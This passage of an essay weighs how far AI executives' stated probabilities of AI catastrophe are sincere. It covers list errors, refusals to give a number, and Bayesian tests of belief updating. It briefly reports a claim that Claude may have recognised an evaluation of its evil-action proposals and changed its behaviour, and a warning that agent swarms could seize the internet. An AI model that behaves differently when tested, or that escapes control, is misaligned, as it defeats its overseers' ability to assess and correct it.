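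Musk's gloomy and cheerful statements often came close together. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, cited a person in the closed forum who said Musk had warned about risks to civilisation. Seven weeks later, Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reported him promising a time when "no job is needed". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, noted that Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he gave his 10% to 20% estimate in October 2024. In July 2025 he launched xAI's model Grok 4 and said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

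These pairs of statements are consistent, since someone who puts catastrophe at 15% should also say that things will most likely go well. Musk may stress one side or the other depending on his audience, and a senator and a Grok customer may come away with very different impressions. That would be a fair complaint about emphasis, but it would not show that he had stated a probability he didn't believe.

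Musk's interview with The Economist in July 2026 comes closer to showing a change, because the editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him about one directly. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), she reminded him that he had once given killer robots a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity and had sounded worried. She said he now seemed relaxed and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk replied that the risk was "not zero", that he had decided to "look on the bright side", and that he couldn't see a way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He added that even if there were a stop button, perhaps nobody should press it, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all".

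Beddoes asked again whether he still thought the chance was 10% to 20%. He answered that in the long run we are all dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said.

By his own account, his attitude changed because he came to think that worrying was useless, which doesn't necessarily mean he became more hopeful about the outcome. But he passed up two chances to confirm the old figure, and "not zero" could describe either 20% or 0.2%. He reportedly told the senators almost exactly the same thing in 2023 as a warning that the risk existed at all, but in 2026 it sounded like reassurance because he had been saying 20%.

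Musk also told Beddoes that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. In February 2026 he had called it "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. If doom includes permanently losing control to AI, his p(doom) is probably above 50%. He doesn't count that loss of control as doom, because he expects the machines to provide "amazing abundance", and he has predicted that money won't matter by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who values human control for its own sake could accept all his forecasts and still call the result a catastrophe.

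Two accounts of the interview attribute a 10% to 20% estimate to Musk, although the number was Beddoes's and Musk wouldn't repeat it. The transcript's publisher placed a summary above the transcript, described as "checked against" it, which states that Musk "maintained" there was a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, a column in Hong Kong's The Standard, credited him with the same range as his own "stark assessment". Anyone who relied on either account would wrongly record that he gave 10% to 20% consistently from 2024 to 2026.

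### Executives with one or two figures

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the oldest and most carefully specified of these answers. In a 2011 question-and-answer session on LessWrong, someone asked him how likely AI was to have consequences on the level of human extinction. Legg distinguished between this happening within a year of something like human-level AI and within a million years. For the one-year case, he answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He stated a condition and a deadline twelve years before most executives had given any number, but his range is so wide that almost no new evidence would force him to change it.

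Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023 during its board's dispute with Sam Altman, has the same range as Legg, 5% to 50%. Sizzltek's *P(doom)*, a saved copy of a volunteer-edited list, takes the figure from a December 2023 New York Times article. The match doesn't mean much, because Legg was assuming that human-level AI had arrived, while Shear's figure is reported without a condition or a deadline. ControlAI quotes Shear in June 2023 calling something much smarter than people "intrinsically pretty dangerous", which explains why he worries but doesn't narrow the range.

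Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, posted "My P(doom) is 50%" on X in December 2024.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave 0% to 10% on a podcast in July 2025, two months before his co-founder Amodei gave 25%. The two estimates may be compatible, because a person can consistently give extinction less than 10% and "things go really, really badly" 25%. If both men were estimating the same event, their figures differed by a factor of at least two and a half.

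Outsiders have sometimes described what people inside the companies think. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in August 2024 that the companies put the chance of losing control and facing extinction at "maybe a 5 or 10%". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime campaigner on AI risk, said in May 2023 that he had met nobody in the laboratories who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Russell's figure is closer to Mann's than to Amodei's, and covers a narrower event than Amodei's. Because these are second-hand reports of unnamed people's opinions, they can't show that any particular executive has been inconsistent.

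Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, is at the other extreme. The lists put him below 0.01%, on the grounds that he thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. In September 2026 Axios quoted him as saying that any guess was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nuclear war is a much more frightening comparison than an asteroid strike, but the two statements are consistent, because almost anything less likely than extinction by asteroid is also a lot less likely than nuclear war.

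### How published lists create false changes

Most people who look up an executive's p(doom) will find it in a list, and these lists contain mistakes that look like changes of mind. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 16 September 2026) gave Musk's figure as 10% to 30%. By December, the live version of the list that Sizzltek had copied gave 10% to 20%. A reader who compared the two would conclude that Musk had cut his upper estimate by a third in under three months.

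He had not done so. Sizzltek's copy, from August 2025, already had the wider range. It cited a March 2024 Business Insider article whose headline has Musk saying there could be a 20% chance of AI destroying humanity. The later version cited the same article for 10% to 20%. None of Musk's dated statements goes above 20%, so the 30% looks like an editor's mistake that someone later corrected. Shendruk may have taken it from an older version of the list or from a website that had copied one.

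The entry for Yoshua Bengio had a similar error. The 2025 copy put him at 50% and the later version has 20%, but both relied on the same Australian news article from July 2023. Bengio's answer in that article was 20%. The 50% was one of his inputs, and an editor seems to have mistaken it for the result. Someone who trusted both versions would think Bengio had become much less worried, but only the volunteers' reading of the interview had changed.

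Some of the dates are also misleading. The December 2026 version gave 23 May 2025 as the date of Legg's 5% to 50% estimate, but that was the day an editor looked up the web page. Legg had given the answer fourteen years earlier. The same version listed Amodei at 10% to 25% and dated the figure to 17 September 2025, the day of the Axios summit, where he said 25%. Anyone plotting these entries over time would place Legg's estimate in the wrong decade and attribute to Amodei a lower bound that he hadn't mentioned in two years.

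The entry for Vitalik Buterin is a better record because its two figures come from separate, dated statements. The 2025 copy had him at about 10%, from a November 2023 post that put his p(doom) at "around 0.1". The later version has 12%, from an August 2025 interview. The two-point rise is still weak evidence that he changed his mind, because he might well have believed 12% all along and rounded it to "around 0.1" the first time.

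Lists can also make people appear to disagree. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, maintains a *List of p(doom) values* that runs from the highest estimate to the lowest and includes some familiar dangers for scale. Amodei appears just above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a risk of about 17%, and Musk a little below it. The midpoints of their usual ranges, 17.5% for Amodei (10% to 25%) and 15% for Musk (10% to 20%), would produce this order. But the ranges mostly overlap, and the two men were talking about different events. PauseAI warns readers that people define doom differently and often leave out the time span, but the ranking is much easier to remember than the warning.

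### The week after Jacob Coxon's resignation

The p(doom) that reached the largest audience came from a staff member, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. In September 2026 Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon on 8 September, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

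The post named both an event and a deadline, which most executives' answers don't, but it left the top of the range open. "More than 10%" could describe a belief of 11% or 60%, and people with those two beliefs should probably make very different decisions about where to work.

Shendruk quoted Hubinger's words accurately but, a few lines later, described them as a claim about the chance that AI destroys us "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over four years is about 2.6% a year, roughly two and a half times the annual risk in Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10% over ten years. A reader who later saw Hubinger's actual figure might wrongly think the head of alignment science had become less worried.

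Shendruk mainly objected that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation instead of data. Axios was more sympathetic. It wrote that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but that people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. If Axios is right about the shorthand, some researchers who say 10% mean roughly "I can't rule it out" and don't intend the number as betting odds of 9 to 1.

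Neither Amodei nor Altman attaches a probability to catastrophe in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report on the two men's statements. In his response on Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and set out a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models under the control of responsible people. He also warned that AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if companies didn't put more time into safeguards. Altman wrote the same weekend that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He said that pacing AI development didn't mean stopping, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be."

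This was a considerable change of policy for Amodei. In January, by Mowshowitz's reading, he had said flatly that others would go ahead regardless. Eight months later he was asking everyone to slow down together. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, he promised to pace its own training for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

Amodei's p(doom) may have risen in between. It may also have stayed at 25% while the danger drew nearer, or while the reaction to Coxon's post made him think that rival companies and governments might finally agree to something. Hubinger's figure doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Human extinction within ten years is only one way things could go really, really badly, so Amodei could have kept saying 25% whether he thought Hubinger's estimate was right or ten times too high.

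## Executives who decline to give a number, and the case for declining

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim have all answered the p(doom) question by saying the probability isn't zero. Sundar Pichai has called the risk high without giving a number, and several other executives dismiss the question.

### Sam Altman

Altman came closest to a number in June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI. He said publicly that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this means a p(doom) above 50%, but he was probably joking, and his later answers are much vaguer.

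The remark people usually quote dates from 2 May 2024, when Altman spoke with MIT president Sally Kornbluth on campus. He disliked the habit of asking people to score their expectation of doom, and said that whether someone picked 2, 10 or 90, "it's not zero". Eastwood reports in *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)* that Altman was glad doomsayers existed but thought it better to ask what needs to happen to make AI safe enough.

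In December 2024 the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Sam Altman whether he had faith that the government, or anybody, would find a way to avoid existential threats from superintelligence. Altman said he had faith in researchers and called himself "a little bit too optimistic by nature", KTVZ reported. In October 2025 he told Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, that the risk was big enough to take seriously. A volunteer-edited list of p(doom) values cites that interview, MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, for an entry of ">0%". At least one copy of the list has put him above 50%, so numbers circulate under his name even though he has declined to give one.

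On 30 July 2026 a reporter from the celebrity-news site TMZ found Altman on Capitol Hill and asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He called the odds "very low" but wouldn't give a number or even a range. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) paraphrases his reason, which was that anyone willing to give an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

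Altman sounded graver in September. On the 2nd he told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters", though he didn't want to "go too doomer". On the 11th, in the week of Hubinger's post, he gave an interview to Fortune's editor. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. When the editor asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as adding that everyone had "a tremendous amount of responsibility", "whether it's 10 or eight or six".

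The 10% came from the question, and Altman offered the lower figures only to argue that the exact number didn't matter, so this is not clear evidence that his estimate rose from "very low" to between 6% and 10%. According to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese report on another long interview, by early October he was again calling the chance that AI ends civilisation "non-zero". He also conceded in that interview that some people use talk of extinction to justify concentrating power, but said that this didn't make the risk unreal.

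### Hassabis, Ibrahim and Pichai

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been answering "non-zero" since February 2024. Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, gave the same answer in August 2026. "It's not zero," she told Fortune. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She put this down to being an engineer. She signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, and *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that she still thinks it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

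Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 that he was optimistic, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe, as Axios reported. Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%.

### Executives who dismiss the question

When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said more cautiously that nothing the industry would work on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risk. Jeff Bezos, whose "overhyped" remark dates from 2018, told Fridman in December 2023 that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Satya Nadella made his "not at all worried" remark in a WIRED interview in June 2023. Jensen Huang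 said in a New Yorker profile that November that he had never worried about the technology. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on *Good Morning America* in June 2023, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

Most of these dismissals commit the speaker to more than an answer of "not zero" would. Huang would contradict himself if he admitted to years of private worry. Bezos's comparison rules out a p(doom) near 50%, and Zuckerberg's 2024 answer has a deadline.

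### What "not zero" rules out

Taken literally, "not zero" excludes only a probability of exactly 0%. Hardly anyone who thinks in probabilities would assign 0%, because no evidence could then change their mind. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's existing odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion can truthfully say "not zero", as can someone who puts it at 99%.

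An answer such as "not zero" is evidence of what an executive believes only to the extent that people with that belief would give it more often than people with a different one. Suppose a journalist thinks an executive's probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 40%. If executives at 1% would say "not zero" 60% of the time, and executives at 40% would say it 50% of the time, the answer should raise the journalist's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 55%. Hearing the same executive repeat it the next year adds almost nothing, because people who have found a safe phrase tend to reuse it.

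In ordinary conversation, "not zero" suggests a low probability, and people don't usually describe a coin's chance of landing heads that way. But that inference is doubtful for Altman, because his 2024 version expressly allowed for 90%.

The bigger problem is that nobody can tell whether an executive's estimate has changed. Altman could have believed the probability was 2% in May 2024 and 30% in October 2026, and both of his "not zero" answers would have been true. "Very low" is his only recent answer that a later statement could contradict, since few people would call 30% very low.

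Altman had reasons to become more worried in the six weeks after his July statement. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than he had expected. But his audience had also changed, from lawmakers and administration officials in Washington in July to a business magazine in September, during a week of public alarm. If he had given a figure both times, somebody could have asked him to explain any difference between them.

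The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* describes a similar pair of interviews. Altman said the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later told the same reporter there had never been a better time to start a company. The article says the two statements don't exactly contradict each other, and that OpenAI "needs both of them believed".

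### The outcome depends on what people do

One reason for declining is that a forecast of catastrophe may change what people do about it, a difficulty that Pichai's remark illustrates. The overall risk is the risk if nobody reacts, multiplied by the chance that a reaction fails. If the risk without a reaction is 10% and a reaction has a 50% chance of succeeding, the overall risk is 5%. If the risk without a reaction is 40%, and this frightens people enough to raise the chance of success to 90%, the overall risk is only 4%. An executive who believed the second set of figures and announced "4%" might reassure people and so prevent the reaction that the estimate depended on.

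The executive could avoid this by giving two conditional forecasts, one assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are and one assuming that they take a particular precaution. Christiano did roughly this in 2023, when he estimated the risk of a takeover with and without efforts to prevent it. Conditional forecasts would also help with the question Altman preferred at MIT, since they show which precautions a person thinks would reduce the risk most.

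Pichai's argument is itself a reason for executives to speak up. People rally against a danger when they know about it, and the heads of AI companies see much of the evidence first. Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" helped cause the alarm in September 2026, and within a week both Altman and Amodei were calling for a slower pace.

### A single figure sounds too precise

A figure such as 10% can sound like a measurement. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. But no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI, so the speaker's job title makes the number seem more authoritative than it is.

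Giving a range would address much of the concern about false precision. An executive who thinks the probability is between 1% and 20% can say so and add that it is a guess. If the executive later said 40%, readers could tell that the estimate had changed, which they couldn't if both answers were "not zero". But Altman also declined to give TMZ a range, so a dislike of false precision can't be his whole reason.

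His "10 or eight or six" suggests that he also thinks the number makes no difference to what companies ought to do. That is plausible for those three figures but not for one in a million, and his own position depends on how large the risk is. If no gamble with humanity were acceptable, any probability above zero would mean that OpenAI should stop work immediately, so presumably he means that the risk has to be below some tolerable level. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. Somebody has to decide how convincing that argument must be, and therefore how much risk to accept.

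赵 reports that in the October interview, Altman compared AI to aviation, which is heavily regulated and still has crashes. He thought the political process, not technology companies alone, should settle how much risk is acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with his refusal to estimate the risk, because legislators who set a limit also need some idea of whether the companies' current plans exceed it.

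### There is no data behind the number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can support a probability by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a well-tested theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count, and there is no accepted theory from which to derive a probability. Forecasters do have records, but for ordinary events such as elections, and their skill may not carry over to something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's (quoted in Shendruk).

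Shendruk also cites a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, in which estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ran from 0% to about 75% within nearly every group. People with access to much the same evidence can't disagree that widely and all be close to the right answer. She argues that the estimates are baseless, so their average is too.

These are good reasons not to put 10% into a cost-benefit calculation as though someone had measured it. Replacing it with 0.1% would make the expected loss a hundred times smaller, and nobody could show which figure was better. But a government that ignores the estimates and does nothing about extinction is still judging the risk, because it is acting as if the probability is small. It has no better data for that judgment than Hubinger has for 10%.

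The objection is much weaker when the question is whether an executive is sincere. Hinton told CNN that such figures are gut feelings, as Axios reported, and he gives one anyway. A guess at the number of beans in a jar may be useless for finding out how many there are, but a person who thinks there are 2,000 and writes down 500 has still misreported the guess.

An executive's hunch also matters because the executive will act on it. A regulator deciding how far to trust a company's promise to stop would want to know whether its chief executive thinks the danger is 1% or 40%, even if either number would be a guess.

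Lack of data does bear on sincerity when a person has no settled estimate. Members of the public whose survey answers changed greatly with the format may have been in that position. Such a person would have to make up a number on the spot, so "I don't know" would be the most accurate answer. Ibrahim may well mean this. That is harder to believe of Altman, who told Fortune that he had had "almost a decade" to prepare for this moment.

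### Whether refusing is evidence of insincerity

One way to judge a refusal is to see what else the person declines to predict. Ibrahim is as sceptical of cheerful forecasts as of gloomy ones. When Fortune raised Musk's claim that money won't matter by 2036, she said, "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like." Altman is less consistent. Royle mentions Altman's prediction that in less than ten years college graduates will be taking well-paid new jobs in space, and there isn't much data for that either.

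An honest person might still treat the two predictions differently, because nobody will hold Altman to a remark about jobs in space, while newspapers were still quoting Amodei's 25% a year after he gave it. An executive with a sincere but shaky estimate has good reason to keep it private.

On a less charitable reading, "not zero" lets an executive hide a belief without lying. Someone who privately thinks the probability is 40% can say it to avoid frightening investors, and someone who thinks it is 0.01% can say it to look responsible. The first case would fit the reassurance hypothesis. The exaggeration hypothesis fits refusals badly, because an executive who wanted publicity from fear would do better to name a large number.

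An executive who declines to give a probability can't be insincere in the sense of stating one they don't believe. The refusal alone is also weak evidence that they are hiding an estimate, because someone who was honestly uncertain would say the same thing. Suspecting concealment is more reasonable when the executive also declines to give a range and a conditional estimate, since those requests address the usual objections to a single figure. Altman has declined to give a range, but there is no record of any of these interviewers asking him how much lower the risk would be if every company slowed down.

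## How to test a series of stated probabilities

Nobody can check a single p(doom) against the truth, but an outsider can test a series of figures from the same executive, because probability theory limits how a rational person's credence can change over time. These limits hold whatever the evidence turns out to be, so the test doesn't require knowing the right figure. An executive whose figures break the limits is either reasoning badly or stating something other than a credence.

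### Why a rational credence has no expected drift

Suppose Elena runs an AI company and puts the risk at 10%. She also expects her estimate a year from now to be 20%, on average, across everything she might learn by then. She already has her reasons for expecting the higher figure, so she should raise her estimate now. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, uses this property as a test. Over many changes of belief, the starting belief should not predict the change.

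The rule is about the average change, though people often mistake it for a rule about direction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an example about the still hypothetical GPT-6. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their overall credence is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. There is an 80% chance that this will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel out, even though the person knows they will probably become more worried.

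A sincere executive's figures could therefore rise for years. Carlsmith illustrates this with a boat trip, an example he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. The passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. The passenger's estimate of the chance of dying starts at 8% and will probably rise to 10% at the one-mile point, although survival is likely throughout. An executive who thinks that superhuman AI is probably coming and is probably survivable is in much the same position.

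A credence can predictably rise only so far. Someone who jumps from 8% to 50% has either learned something surprising or misjudged the danger earlier. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold. If someone at 10% saw a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, their expected future credence would be at least 12%, which is higher than their current one. The limit is strict for very low figures. Yann LeCun, who puts the probability below 0.01%, should see at most a one in a thousand chance that he will ever reach 10%.

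Carlsmith broke the rule himself in 2021, when he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, so his 5% implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival when such systems arrived. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He allows that new evidence may explain some of the increase, but he advises people in his position to say "oops" and move to the better number, however bad it makes the earlier one look. An executive whose p(doom) doubles without any obvious news may also be correcting a mistake, and one who sticks to an old figure to seem consistent would be less sincere.

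The stated probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date should also tend to fall as long as no catastrophe occurs. One reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined a risk of 1% a year until 2050 and none afterwards. Someone who believed this would say 21% at the end of 2026 and, if humanity was still around, 11% at the end of 2038. The average of the forecaster's possible future credences still equals the current one, because it includes the futures in which catastrophe strikes and the credence jumps to 100%. But if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to record the 100%. Every record that anyone can examine comes from a world that has survived so far, so one would expect a slow decline both from an honest forecaster and from an executive who is gradually becoming more reassuring for the sake of investors.

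### How much a rational forecaster changes their mind

The martingale property also limits how much a credence should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people whose credences keep moving should, on average, be getting more certain.

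The proof takes a few lines of algebra. When a credence goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

By the martingale property, the average value of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. This is true of every step, so the sum over any number of steps also averages zero.

For example, the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average of the two totals is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

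Real forecasters change their probabilities too much. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain all of the excess, since that would require random errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. The excess also tended to persist in the same people. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

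These volunteers had no obvious reason to misstate their beliefs about foreign elections. Excess movement is evidently common among people who are telling the truth, so it would be poor evidence of dishonesty in an executive's record.

### Two examples from p(doom)

An executive might say 10%, 25%, 10%, 25% and 10% in five successive interviews. Each change is 15 percentage points and adds 0.15², or 0.0225, so the total movement is 0.09. For a belief that starts at 10%, the expected total movement from the first answer until the truth is known is also 0.09, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The executive's answers have already moved that much, but uncertainty hasn't fallen, because the credence is back where it began.

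An expected value is only an average, so some rational forecasters will exceed it by a lot. For a single belief that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational person has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. Reaching that level would take 73 swings of 15 points. They describe this kind of cutoff as very conservative because it must allow for every possible pattern of evidence.

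Another reader of Carlsmith's essay used a sharper argument about beliefs that swing between two fixed levels. In this example, a rational credence of 10% has at most a 10/25 chance of ever reaching 25%, because if the chance were higher, the credence should already be above 10%. Someone at 25% is 75% confident that there will be no catastrophe, and by the same rule, the chance of that confidence ever reaching 90% is at most 75/90. The chance of a round trip from 10% to 25% and back is the product of the two, or at most one in three. Two round trips have at most a one in nine chance, and three have less than a 4% chance.

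Six swings would therefore be enough to cast doubt on the figures if the analyst chose the two levels before looking at the record, because almost any erratic series contains some pattern that looks improbable in hindsight. An executive who always thinks "10% to 25%" could also produce the series by mentioning a different end of the range each time.

Amodei's record is much shorter. The midpoint of his October 2023 range was 17.5%, and in September 2025 he said 25%. The movement is 0.075², or about 0.0056. His uncertainty rose by 0.043, from 0.144 to 0.188, because 25% is closer to an even chance. Counting that rise as a negative fall, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 0.049.

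We can't infer from this excess whether Amodei was rational, let alone sincere. When the starting probability is below 50%, any increase produces an excess and any decrease produces a shortfall. Suppose that in 2023 he expected to learn something that would move him to either 25% or 10%, with equal chances. That would have been rational, and half the time it would have produced this same excess. The calculation also depends on using midpoints, since the top of his range didn't move.

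Any conclusion would require many more changes from many more people. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the movement in the whole dataset adds up to at least 3. That would take about 530 changes of 7.5 points, the size of Amodei's. Twenty executives who answered every three months would need almost seven years to reach that total, even if every answer changed by that much. Thirty-four people who started at 10% would be enough if one could follow each belief until the truth was known, but the question of extinction may stay open indefinitely.

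Even with a dataset of that size, the test might miss a real fault. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who treated each piece of evidence as somewhat stronger than it was. The test detected this mistake 23% of the time with 30 belief histories of up to 100 pieces of evidence each, and 62% of the time with 100 histories. Those histories were independent, but executives read the same news and listen to each other, so twenty executives would supply much less information than twenty unrelated forecasters.

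Small random errors are a bigger problem for p(doom) than for ordinary forecasts. If an executive's answers vary around their credence with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the errors add an average of 0.005 to the excess movement at every step, nearly as much as Amodei's entire movement in two years. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both the drift test and the movement test to AI agents and found that the tests could classify a rational agent as overreacting.

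### What a consistent lie looks like

Suppose Felix privately believes the risk is 40% but, to avoid alarming investors, always states half of his credence, so he says 20%. When bad news takes him to 50%, he says 25%, and when good news takes him to 30%, he says 15%. If his credences have no expected drift, his stated figures have none either. They also satisfy the movement result, because it follows from the martingale property alone. Nobody could therefore detect the halving from his stated figures while the question stays open, however many he gave.

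Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test does not reject beliefs that would be reasonable for someone who had seen completely different evidence. The test can show that a series of numbers is incoherent, but a false series can be as coherent as a true one.

Catching Felix would require a situation in which his reasons for shading the number change while his belief stays the same, or his belief changes while those reasons stay the same. This is why it helps to compare a speaker's answers across audiences, before and after major evidence, and before and after changes in the speaker's interests.

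### Different audiences in a short period

A person's credence does not depend on the audience, so a sincere executive who answers the same question before investors on Monday and a Senate committee on Thursday, with no important news in between, should give roughly the same figure both times. The figure given to investors would probably be higher than the one given to the committee under the exaggeration hypothesis, and lower under the reassurance hypothesis.

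Finance offers a precedent, since the same professionals speak to the public and to private clients. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes earlier research that found stockbrokers' analysts often publish overly optimistic recommendations to generate trades from ordinary investors. Other studies found that analysts also give useful information to a small circle of fund managers through their social networks.

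AI executives make most of their recorded statements in public, where all their audiences can read them. A dishonest executive who expects journalists to compare these statements will give the same false figure everywhere, and so will appear as consistent as an honest one. The most important comparison is therefore between public and private statements. Jacob Coxon's resignation post alleged a difference of this kind, but an outsider would need a record of the private conversation to confirm it.

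A sincere speaker may also give two audiences different numbers because the audiences asked about different events. Even with identical wording, someone could be more worried after an hour of questions about bioweapons than after an hour about curing cancer. A difference of only a few percentage points is weak evidence of anything.

Critics can also too easily explain a difference after seeing it. If an executive gives senators the higher figure, a critic can say the executive is raising alarm to win favourable regulation, and if senators hear the lower figure, that the executive is calming them to avoid regulation. A fair test requires the critic to predict, before seeing the figures, which audience will hear the higher one and why.

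Musk comes closest to having such a record. The 20% he gave in February 2025 is close to what he told Senator Ted Cruz the next month. This is only slight evidence that he doesn't adjust his figures for each listener, because Cruz was interviewing him for a public audience, and there is no particular reason to think Musk wanted that audience to be calmer or more frightened than any other.

### Before and after major evidence

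A sincere forecaster's stated probability should change when something important and unexpected happens. An executive who is reciting a number may keep it the same because the company's message hasn't changed, or may wait to see how the public reacts before changing it.

The word "unexpected" makes this hard to apply. In Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, a frightening model raises the forecaster's credence by only 8 points because they were already 80% sure it was coming. If an executive had been 99% sure, their credence would barely change. Executives also see their own companies' models before the public does, so an interview given before a release may take place months after the executive learned what the model can do. Any change in their credence may have already happened by then.

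People don't always agree on whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower an estimate. The engineer Carl Feynman, who worked in AI for decades and is not an executive, described how his p(doom) had changed in a comment on an interview that Liron Shapira published. He started at about 50% "based on feels", rose into the 70s and later came down to 41%. One of his last two changes followed a measurement of how often Anthropic's Claude proposed evil actions. The rate had been creeping up and then suddenly fell to zero. Feynman raised his p(doom) because he thought Claude had become clever enough to recognise the test, though many people would take the drop as good news. In the other change, he lowered it when prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence.

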